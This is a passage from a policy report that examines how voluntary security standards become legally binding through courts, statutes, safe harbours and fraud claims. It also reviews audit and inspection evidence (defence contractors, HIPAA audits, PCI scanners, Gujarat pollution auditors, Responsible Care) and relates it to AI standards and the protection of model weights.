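Security standards can also be used as evidence in lawsuits. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites a South Carolina court that called industry standards "often highly probative" of the care a defendant owed, and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as relevant but not conclusive. Most states also let juries hear about industry standards in claims over defective products, where the injured person need not prove carelessness. When courts consider punitive damages, they tend to treat compliance as a sign of good faith. Exceptions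 include a manufacturer that followed the standards but resisted safer designs to save money, and a company that knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it.

From this Fryc concludes that two AI standards are turning into "de facto legal requirements": NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The cases support a weaker conclusion, that a standard is evidence either side can use. A company that ignored a widely adopted standard will have to explain why, and one that followed it can still lose if it left out a cheap and obvious extra precaution.

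The tugboat reasoning would work better for some safeguards against the theft of an AI model's weights than for others. RAND's experts largely agreed about the basic protections, so a developer that left out two-step login would be in roughly the tug owner's position. But a completely isolated network is not cheap, and a judge deciding whether reasonable care required one would hear serious experts on both sides.

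### When a law or contract names the standard

Incorporation by reference removes much of this uncertainty. A statute, regulation or contract names an outside document and makes its contents binding. A judge then has to decide only whether the company followed the standard, not whether a careful company would have. PCI DSS becomes binding this way through merchants' contracts, and CMMC through a federal regulation.

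The effect of a legal reference also depends on which version of the standard it cites. The CMMC regulation names Revision 2 of SP 800-171, so a later NIST revision does not change contractors' obligations until the defence department amends the rule. Other laws cite the "current version" of a standard. This keeps the law up to date, but it also lets the body that writes the standard, which may be a private committee, change what the law requires without a legislative vote.

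Colorado's AI Act was the first US attempt to do this for AI. It required deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, to run a risk management programme aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Fryc reports that a state working group later dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revisions. Montana's law covers only AI in critical infrastructure, and it requires deployers to consider outside standards in their risk frameworks but not to meet them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose how they handle such standards.

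Another difficulty with phrases such as "another nationally or internationally recognized framework" is that somebody has to decide which frameworks qualify. A New York bill, S 1169, would give that power to the state's attorney general. Most of the other bills that Fryc surveyed do not specify who decides, so a company might learn only in litigation that the framework it chose does not qualify.

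### Presumptions of conformity

A legislature can also keep a standard voluntary but create a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start by assuming that a company that follows the named standard has met the law. The European Union's harmonised standards have this effect. A company may satisfy the law in some other way, but it must then show that its approach is sufficient.

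A Washington state bill, HB 2157, would apply this approach to AI. According to Fryc, the bill would presume that developers and deployers conform to the statute if they follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Deployers that use another standard of similar rigour would also get a rebuttable presumption, which an opponent can overturn with evidence.

This presumption gives a company a considerable advantage, because its opponent bears the burden of proof. It also makes the content of the standard very important. For instance, if a law presumed good security from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate alone, the level of risk that management was willing to accept would in effect become the legal threshold unless someone challenged it.

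### Ohio's safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets stated conditions. In 2018, Ohio became the first state to create one for data breaches, according to ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018). California had just taken the opposite approach by giving people a right to sue companies that fail to maintain reasonable security.

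The statute, Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, offers an affirmative defence. This is a defence that can defeat a claim even if the accusations are true, but the defendant has to prove it. To qualify, a business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. It can choose from these:

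- the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or NIST's longer catalogues SP 800-53 and SP 800-171
- FedRAMP's security assessment framework
- the Center for Internet Security's list of critical controls
- the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which includes ISO/IEC 27001.

PCI DSS counts only in combination with one of the other frameworks. A business that is already under certain federal security laws, such as a hospital, can rely on those rules instead, but it must reasonably conform to all of them. After a framework is revised, the business has one year to conform to the new version. What the law requires also depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the information, the cost of security tools and the resources available.

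The protection covers only tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security led to a breach of personal information. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* points out that the defence does not apply to claims based on a contract or a statute, or to actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), though a good security programme would still help the company in those cases. A merchant in a contract dispute with its bank over PCI DSS therefore could not use the defence. Neither could an AI developer sued over stolen model weights, because weights are not information about an individual.

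The newer AI laws extend the idea beyond data breaches. Texas gives developers and deployers an affirmative defence if they comply with the NIST AI framework or another recognised one. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI developers from product liability suits. To qualify, according to Fryc, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet. The data sheet would cover the system's intended uses, its training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that draws on outside standards.

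### Real investment or paperwork

Supporters of safe harbours think these laws get companies to invest in security without telling them how. The Ohio State Bar Association praised Ohio's law for improving security without "one-size-fits-all requirements". Several of the law's conditions support this view. To qualify, a business must have a written security programme and follow it. It must keep up with revisions to the framework it uses, and a large company with sensitive data has to do more than a small shop. The law also gives small businesses a list of reputable frameworks to choose from, which is more useful than a general instruction to take reasonable measures.

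The opposing worry is that companies will gain legal protection by producing paperwork. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that many of the listed frameworks have no standard certification process, so a company may struggle to prove that it conforms. The obvious response is to keep more records, which may or may not improve security.

The duty to comply with one's own programme can also discourage precise commitments. Suppose two retailers each take three days to close departing employees' accounts. The one whose programme requires closure within 24 hours has plainly broken it and may lose the defence, while the one whose programme says "promptly" can argue that it complied. A lawyer who noticed this would advise clients to write vaguer programmes, though a programme that is too vague might no longer conform to the framework.

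A columnist in The Akron Legal News doubted that Ohio's law was a safe harbour, since the defence does not automatically excuse anyone and the courts would have to work out its effect, but he still thought it a good start. That uncertainty helps the law's supporters in one respect, because a judge who examines what a company did before a breach can look beyond its documents. The paperwork objection applies more strongly to the product liability bills, because the developer would fill in its own data sheet against "industry best practices" that its own industry largely defines.

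The value of a legal defence against breach claims also depends on how likely victims are to win in court. If they rarely win, a company has little reason to invest in qualifying for the defence. The early commentary on Ohio's law consists of lawyers' predictions, which cannot show whether businesses there became more secure.

### False statements about security

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force when a company says it follows the standard. If others relied on that statement, the legal question is whether it was true. A judge does not have to decide whether the standard was good or whether the law required it.

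The most prominent test of this was the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The SEC, which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged, among other things, that a security statement on the company's website described better practices than the company had. In July 2024 the court dismissed much of the case but let the fraud claims over the security statement go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The court therefore accepted that a public description of security practices could be the basis of a securities fraud case, but it did not find that SolarWinds had lied.

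No court will do so in this case. On 2 July 2025 the two sides told the judge that they had agreed a settlement in principle, which still needed the commissioners' approval. On 20 November they instead asked for the case to be dismissed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced a dismissal "with prejudice", which means the agency cannot sue again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side pays the other's costs, and the defendants give up any related claims against the agency. The SEC said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), the stipulation does not explain what changed after July.

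The 2024 ruling still stands, and other judges can follow it, though a trial court's decision does not bind them. The dismissal mostly affects how likely the SEC is to bring such a case again. Companies that sell to the government face a separate risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. A defence contractor that knowingly affirms a CMMC score it has not earned therefore risks liability, even while the department has suspended outside assessments.

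Because a company can be liable for false statements about its security, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can say nothing, or say something too vague to be false. The AI developer that promised security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels left very little for a court to compare with the facts.

### LabMD and the limits of "reasonable" security

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" business practices, and it has treated poor data security as one. Its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, shows what can go wrong when a legal order repeats the general language of voluntary standards.

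Around 2005, someone at LabMD, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people (Tjoflat, 2018, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*). Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

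LabMD had firewalls, antivirus software, staff training, access controls and inspections as part of an effort to comply with medical privacy rules. The FTC listed security measures it thought were missing, such as penetration tests, limits on which employees could see patient data, and updates for old operating systems. It argued that these gaps, taken together, were unfair to consumers. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the agency had not proved that the exposure caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to run for at least 20 years.

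LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, asked a federal appeals court to throw out the order, and in 2018 the court did. Judge Tjoflat, who wrote the opinion, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been negligent and unfair. He considered only whether a court could enforce the order, and he did so by imagining an attempt to enforce it.

The FTC might tell a judge that LabMD's programme is not reasonably designed because it lacks some safeguard, *x*. LabMD would call an expert to testify that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and the FTC would call an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The order neither mentions *x* nor gives the judge a way to choose between the experts, so the FTC could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as the law requires. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the agency could return to demand *y* and then *z*,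 and the court would end up managing the company. Each violation of such an order could cost up to $41,484, or that much per day, and Tjoflat held that a company facing such penalties must be able to tell in advance what the order forbids.

The ruling does not prevent the FTC from enforcing data security. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. The agency can also write general rules if it defines the unfair practices specifically. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, saw a wider threat, because many of the FTC's other settlements also rely on evolving industry standards rather than fixed rules. TeachPrivacy thought the opinion could have been worse for the FTC, which had chosen a weak case. TeachPrivacy's reading seems closer to what the court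 decided, since the court left open whether poor security can be unfair and ruled only on the remedy.

The decision can be reconciled with the tugboat case, even though Tjoflat traced the FTC's idea of unfairness to the law of negligence. Hand was deciding, after a single loss, whether a radio would have been a reasonable precaution. The FTC's order covered everything LabMD might do with its computers for two decades. A court can judge one precaution after the fact much more easily than it can punish someone for disobeying a standing instruction to be reasonable.

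Ohio's phrase "reasonably conforms" is about as vague as "reasonably designed", and the same two experts could disagree about it. But in Ohio the company bears the burden of proving its defence, so evenly matched expert testimony counts against the company, rather than against the regulator as in the LabMD scenario.

### What a promise of "best practice" is worth

Suppose an AI developer announces that it protects its model weights "in line with industry best practice", and an employee then steals a copy. In a negligence suit, the developer could show that its rivals took similar precautions, but the court could still find that all of them took too little care. That finding would be of some use to the people harmed, but only after the theft, and only if they could show that a better safeguard would have prevented it.

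A regulator that had ordered the developer to follow best practice would face the problem of *x*, *y* and *z*. This could be worse than it was for medical laboratories, because there are only a few leading AI developers to compare and they keep many details of their security private. A fraud claim would also be difficult, because the regulator or investor would have to show that the developer's practices were so far below its rivals' that the statement was misleading. The developer could dispute which rivals it should be compared with.

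If the developer had instead promised that no single employee could copy the weights without a colleague's approval, one entry in an access log could show that the promise was false. A court could also order the company to keep the promise without having to define reasonable security. A regulator can get the same precision and still leave the choice of method to the company by asking it to write a security plan, approving the plan, and then enforcing it. But a company left to itself has good reason to prefer the vaguer promise, which limits its legal exposure.

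## What inspectors found when they checked

Government auditors and academic researchers have sometimes checked organisations that claimed to meet a security standard or were legally required to. Mitch and colleagues reviewed several of these checks and concluded that organisations are less likely to comply fully when nobody independent verifies their claims. The records behind this conclusion vary in quality, and several reflect as badly on the overseers as on the organisations they were meant to oversee.

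### Defence contractors that vouched for themselves

Before CMMC, defence contracts required companies holding controlled unclassified information to meet NIST SP 800-171, and the defence department mostly took their word that they did. In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check. The DoD Office of Inspector General published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019).

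The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million, without using statistical sampling. Seventeen were unsuitable, for example because the contract had expired or the company kept the information only on government networks. The auditors assessed the other nine and added a tenth company from an earlier audit. At one of the ten they looked only at a single security incident, so their findings on safeguards cover nine companies, all of which had deficiencies.

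| What the contractor did wrong | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Left idle sessions unlocked too long or set too loose a limit on failed logins | 8 |
| Allowed weak passwords | 7 |
| Left known vulnerabilities unfixed for too long | 6 |
| Did not protect information on removable media, such as USB sticks | 6 |
| Did not match staff access to staff duties | 3 |
| Did not record or review system activity | 3 |
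| Did not identify vulnerabilities | 2 |

Missing or incomplete multi-factor login was another common problem, but the audit report gives inconsistent counts. Its summary says seven companies did not enforce it, while its detailed findings list nine: two that did not use it for their networks and seven that had not put it on every workstation.

Some of the eight companies in the figure for unlocked sessions and failed logins had chosen settings that SP 800-171 allowed but the auditors thought unwise. SP 800-171 requires a limit on both but gives no numbers. The auditors compared the companies with the department's internal standard of 15 minutes and three attempts, which did not bind contractors. They accepted that five companies had met the intent of the failed-login rule by weighing the risks and choosing their own limit. The inspector general recommended making the department's numbers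 mandatory for contractors. The chief information officer's deputy refused, arguing that federal rules on this kind of information did not allow it, and the inspector general disagreed.

The evidence is stronger where companies broke their own rules. One contractor's policy required it to fix serious vulnerabilities within 48 hours, but it left five unfixed from August to December 2018. Another had known about a serious flaw in its Microsoft software since December 2015 and had not fixed it by September 2018. A small contractor's system administrator told the auditors that multi-factor login would be a financial hardship and was not standard for small businesses. The second reason appeals to industry custom, which carries little weight when the contract names the standard. The same company left idle computers unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords.

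The department's own officials had done little to find this out. A lawyer for a Navy command considered a contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written security plans, although a plan describes safeguards without showing that they exist. A 2017 policy memo to contracting offices stated that the clause did not require the government to monitor compliance. The department also did not know which of its contractors held the information.

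The audit cannot establish a failure rate for all 12,075 companies, because the auditors did not choose the nine they checked at random. In a random sample, finding deficiencies at all nine would have made a true rate below about 70 per cent unlikely. The audit does show that companies can certify themselves despite obvious gaps and that the customer may not notice. According to Mitch and colleagues, the findings prompted the department to move to outside assessments, the part of CMMC it suspended in 2026.

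### Health organisations and their risk assessments

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law behind the medical privacy rules, binds health organisations whether or not they sell to the government. It applies to "covered entities", mainly hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and to "business associates", such as billing companies, that handle patient records for them. A 2009 law required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to audit both groups periodically. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers its second round of audits.

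The office sorted covered entities into categories, such as type of provider, and drew from each at random to get 166 organisations, most of them health care providers. It then combined their lists of business associates and drew 41 of those at random. All the audits were desk reviews without site visits, and organisations had ten business days to send in their documents.

The office randomly assigned 63 of the 166 covered entities to a security audit and examined the rest on privacy and breach notification. It checked all 41 business associates on security. The security audits covered only two requirements, that an organisation analyse the risks to its electronic patient records and that it then reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The office scored each effort from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no serious attempt, and treated a 1 or 2 as acceptable.

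Only nine of the 63 covered entities (14 per cent) had an acceptable risk analysis, and none of them scored a 1. Among business associates, 17 per cent had an acceptable analysis. Ninety-four per cent of covered entities and 88 per cent of business associates fell short on managing the risks. Some organisations submitted irrelevant documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a staff form on conflicts of interest. Others submitted a template policy manual with no sign that anyone had adapted or used it. Some had assumed that buying a security product satisfied all the security rules.

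Covered entities did much better on some simpler duties. In the privacy and breach audits, 71 per cent had notified patients of breaches on time, and most of those with a website had posted their privacy notice prominently. They did better possibly because patients and regulators can see whether a notice has been posted, while hardly anyone outside a hospital asks for its risk analysis.

Random selection makes these results more informative than the Pentagon's. If we treat the 63 covered entities as a simple random sample, the true share with an acceptable risk analysis was probably between 8 and 25 per cent. But the office chose these two requirements partly because earlier audits and investigations had found problems with them, so the results are likely to be worse than those from a check of all the security rules. The office also screened out organisations already under investigation,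 which may have made the results look slightly better.

A desk review can also fail an organisation for bad paperwork even when its security is good. Of the 56 organisations that replied to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread either the law or the request for documents. A desk review can equally pass an organisation with good paperwork and weak security, because nobody tested whether the documented safeguards would stop an intruder.

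### A test shop with 35 planted flaws

Private companies check compliance with PCI DSS, and they check most online merchants remotely. A merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security and passes a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company probes its website over the internet. On-site audits are generally compulsory only for the merchants with the most card transactions. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the card industry's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

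The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which were on the official list of approved scanners. After each scan they fixed only the flaws the company told them to fix, then ordered another, until the shop passed. All six companies certified it with major flaws still in place. The best scanner detected 21 of the 29 flaws and certified the shop with seven remaining, all of which the rules required merchants to fix. The worst, which was not on the approved list, detected seven and certified the shop with 25 remaining.

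None of the six scanners reported that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found the two login forms that would let an attacker issue commands to the shop's database. All six detected that the database was reachable from the internet. The official guidelines treat this as a reason to fail a merchant, but only two of the companies required a fix.

More expensive scans were not reliably stricter. A service priced at $2,995 a year certified the shop with 18 flaws still present, while one at $250 left 15. Another company charged $495 for scans that ran on the $2,995 company's system, so the six services provided only five independent tests. That is too few to say whether approved scanners are generally better than the others.

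The researchers also checked 1,203 real shops, using a tool with 17 tests that would not disrupt a live website. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This is weaker evidence than the test shop provides. The researchers assumed that most of the shops held a certificate, because banks require one, but could not confirm it. By far the most common of these flaws, found in 63 per cent of shops, was a missing check on program code loaded from other websites. An attacker needs some effort to exploit it. More dangerous flaws were less common. For example, 14 per cent of shops handled sensitive information over unencrypted connections, and 9 per cent ran remote-access software with known vulnerabilities.

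Even a perfect scanner would leave much of the standard unchecked. The fullest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and by the researchers' count a scanner can verify 31 of the answers. For the rest, a small merchant's bank mostly has to rely on the merchant's honesty and competence. The retailer Target was officially compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013 because of poor practices inside its network, which an external scan would not have reached.

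Rahaman and colleagues also point out that scanning companies, like accounting firms, risk losing clients by failing them. Inspection records cannot show how much this matters, because measuring it would take an experiment that changes who chooses and pays the checker. The council that runs PCI DSS can act against lax scanners. It told the researchers that it regularly warns scanners or removes them from the approved list, and that it keeps changing its test systems so that scanning companies cannot learn the answers. It also passed the study to the firms that run those systems. A private regime can therefore respond to evidence of problems with its checkers, but in this case the evidence came from outside researchers with a budget of $1,198.

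### The allegations against Delve

In spring 2026, Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain compliance reports such as SOC 2, faced accusations that some of those reports were worthless. The details spread widely online, mostly second- or third-hand. A commenter in the discussion thread *Delve removed from Y Combinator* quoted a summary alleging that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text, and that the auditors' conclusions were filled in before clients had submitted descriptions of their companies. Another commenter linked to the original accusations but had only skimmed them and did not endorse them.

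The two allegations differ in seriousness. SOC 2 opinions follow a standard form, so some repeated wording is normal, and how much it matters depends on which passages matched. If an auditor's conclusion was written before the auditor had seen any evidence, that would be much worse, because the report would provide no assurance.

Delve responded in early April. Infinity Compliance, an online publication, reports that the company said its internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer. A day later, Delve confirmed it had parted ways with its investor Y Combinator. Kaushik, one of its founders, apologised publicly for operational gaps during rapid growth. He said the company took the allegations seriously and promised a new network of auditors, along with free repeat audits and penetration tests for all customers.

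According to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarised TechCrunch's coverage, Delve also said it had removed substandard audit firms from its network and that its document templates were only starting points. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve did not admit in these statements that anyone had fabricated a report, but by removing the firms it acknowledged that some auditors were not good enough. Businesses had already relied on those auditors' reports. They would have seen the finished report and the auditor's signature but not the working papers, so they had little chance of noticing a problem.

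### The electric grid before and after 2005

The US electric grid is a rare example of an industry that has operated under both voluntary and binding standards. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of NERC. For decades NERC had no legal power to enforce its voluntary standards, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked Congress for more authority. The largest blackout in the grid's history came in 2003, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards mandatory and allowed penalties.

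Mitch and colleagues use this history to show what a regime without legal authority lacks. It is good evidence that some companies didn't follow the voluntary rules, even in an industry where one company's failure can black out its neighbours. But the evidence comes from NERC's own history of itself, and NERC gained power when the rules became binding. The history also doesn't show how much safer the law made the grid, because many other things changed after 2003 and utilities kept breaking the rules. NERC reached a $10 million settlement with one of them in 2019, more than a decade after Congress acted.

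In a 2019 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid standards did not fully cover the practices recommended in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. A utility could therefore pass every mandatory audit and still lack safeguards that a company following the framework would have considered. Making the grid standards legally binding had improved enforcement but had not ensured that the requirements were complete.

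### Regulators with too few staff and out-of-date rules

Inspectors have also examined the agencies that run binding regimes, and the results are poor. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. Mitch and colleagues, citing the health department's inspector general, report that the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and reported incidents rose substantially. With 60 investigators, there was about one for every 16,000 organisations. In 2024 the inspector general also concluded that the audits were too narrow to assess effectively how well organisations protect electronic records.

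In the 2016–2017 round, the office audited 104 organisations on security, about one in 10,000 of those the law covers, and asked each about two requirements. If random audits were the only way of catching offenders, a fine would have to be thousands of times larger than the savings from non-compliance to deter anyone. Complaints and breach reports also trigger investigations, which raises the odds of getting caught. But an organisation with no breaches or complaints can go for years without a risk analysis before anyone asks to see one.

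FedRAMP had the opposite problem, as more companies wanted a check than it could handle. Its strict requirements did not protect agencies that used unauthorised services during the backlog. A slow, thorough check can protect people less than a faster, less thorough one if they stop waiting for it.

The chemical-plant programme, CFATS, fell behind in another way, by not updating its cybersecurity guidance. GAO reported in 2020 that the guidance dated from 2009. Officials worked with individual plants on their security plans, which may have partly made up for the outdated guidance. When the programme's authority lapsed in 2023, its standards immediately became voluntary in effect, although no one had decided that the danger had passed.

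### Why failure rates cannot rank the regimes

The failure rates for health organisations and online shops measure different things. Inspectors assessed health organisations on their documents and found that 94 per cent fell short on risk management, though an organisation that failed might have had an excellent website. Among online shops, 86 per cent had a disqualifying flaw, and one missing check on outside code was enough to fail. Both rates could have been quite different if the two groups of inspectors had swapped methods.

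Regulators also choose where to look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, directs inspections towards plants with recurring or serious problems. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it means they find more trouble on the average visit than there is at the average plant. Random audits give a fairer picture of an industry, but they waste more visits on organisations that are doing well, so a regulator with few staff will generally prefer to focus on catching offenders.

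A low number of reported breaches may mean good security or poor detection, because organisations have to notice a breach before they can report it. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 defence contractors reported 248 security incidents. We can't tell from this how many others had an intruder and never knew, and three of the nine contractors in the 2019 audit weren't properly recording or reviewing activity on their systems. In the health audits, 32 of the 41 business associates said they had never had a breach of patient records. But only seven of the 41 had an acceptable risk analysis, and many business associates told the HHS Office for Civil Rights that they had not known they had to report breaches.

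For these reasons, the inspection records support a narrow conclusion about verification better than they support any ranking of voluntary and binding rules. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on actual security to rank the two. A ranking would require something like running the same simulated attack on randomly chosen organisations under each regime. The test shop is the closest example in the record, because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves and so, unlike an ordinary inspector, knew exactly what each scanner had missed.

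## Experiments and statistical studies on mandates, self-regulation and audits

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they check no longer choose or pay them and someone else rechecks their work. Other researchers have used random inspections, emissions data and hospital breach reports to separate the effect of a rule from the characteristics of the firms that follow it. The randomized experiments concern pollution and workplace injuries, while the studies of information security rely on statistical comparisons, which are weaker evidence of cause.

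### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and it can close a factory that submits no audit. This is formally a binding regime with outside verification, but auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, much less than taking the samples costs.

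Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new audit system and kept the rest under the existing one. The new system differed from the old one in four ways.

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
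3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks" but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. The standard error, a measure of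 statistical uncertainty, was 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparisons within each firm showed that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

The factories responded by cutting pollution, which six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.10. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits exposed the worst polluters to severe penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close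 a factory or cut off its power for a reading less than 50 per cent above the limit, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also affect the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who earns more but still needs the factory's approval to be rehired can keep the extra money and go on pleasing the factory. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and backcheckers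 to start colluding. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions.

The most useful result for security audits is probably that Gujarat's existing safeguards did not produce reliable reports while the factory chose and paid the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements. Those safeguards were a legal mandate, qualified auditors, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, and severe penalties for cheating.

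### Random safety inspections in California

Most inspections target firms with violations or complaints, as Scientific American's *Job Killer?* explains, so simply comparing inspected firms with others is misleading. A firm that has just had an unusually bad year also tends to improve anyway, which can make an inspection look more effective than it was.

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which avoids both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages,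 sales, credit ratings or survival.

This is good evidence that government inspection can improve safety itself, as well as the paperwork. The study found "no detectable" harm to business, but 818 workplaces may be too few to reveal a small one. The sample was made up of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary under the same title (2012), and a large company with a compliance department might respond differently. The study also compares inspection with no inspection under the same safety law, so it supports checking and enforcing rules but cannot show what would happen if the rules became voluntary.

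### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1989 the US chemical industry's main trade association created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The chief executive signed each assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but never had for poor performance, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals can punish one another.

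*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. By 1996, 160 of the firms belonged to the programme.

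Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members when the programme began. After that, members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members (standard error 0.014), on a scale where the standard deviation across firms was 0.8. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

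The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to non-members, which would be an unintended benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make those emissions look higher, or they may already have made the cheapest improvements. The study's biggest weakness is that firms chose whether to join, and statistical adjustments can only remove measured differences between firms.

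The results match two standard predictions about voluntary schemes. One is adverse selection, in which poor performers join because they have the most to gain from a good reputation. The other is moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they have joined because nobody will find out. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both, along with free riding.

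Self-regulation has a better record in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, US plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's conclusion that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the institute was backed by the threat of government action, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical firms and faced less competition, so the threat of government action may not account for all of the difference between the two industries' records.

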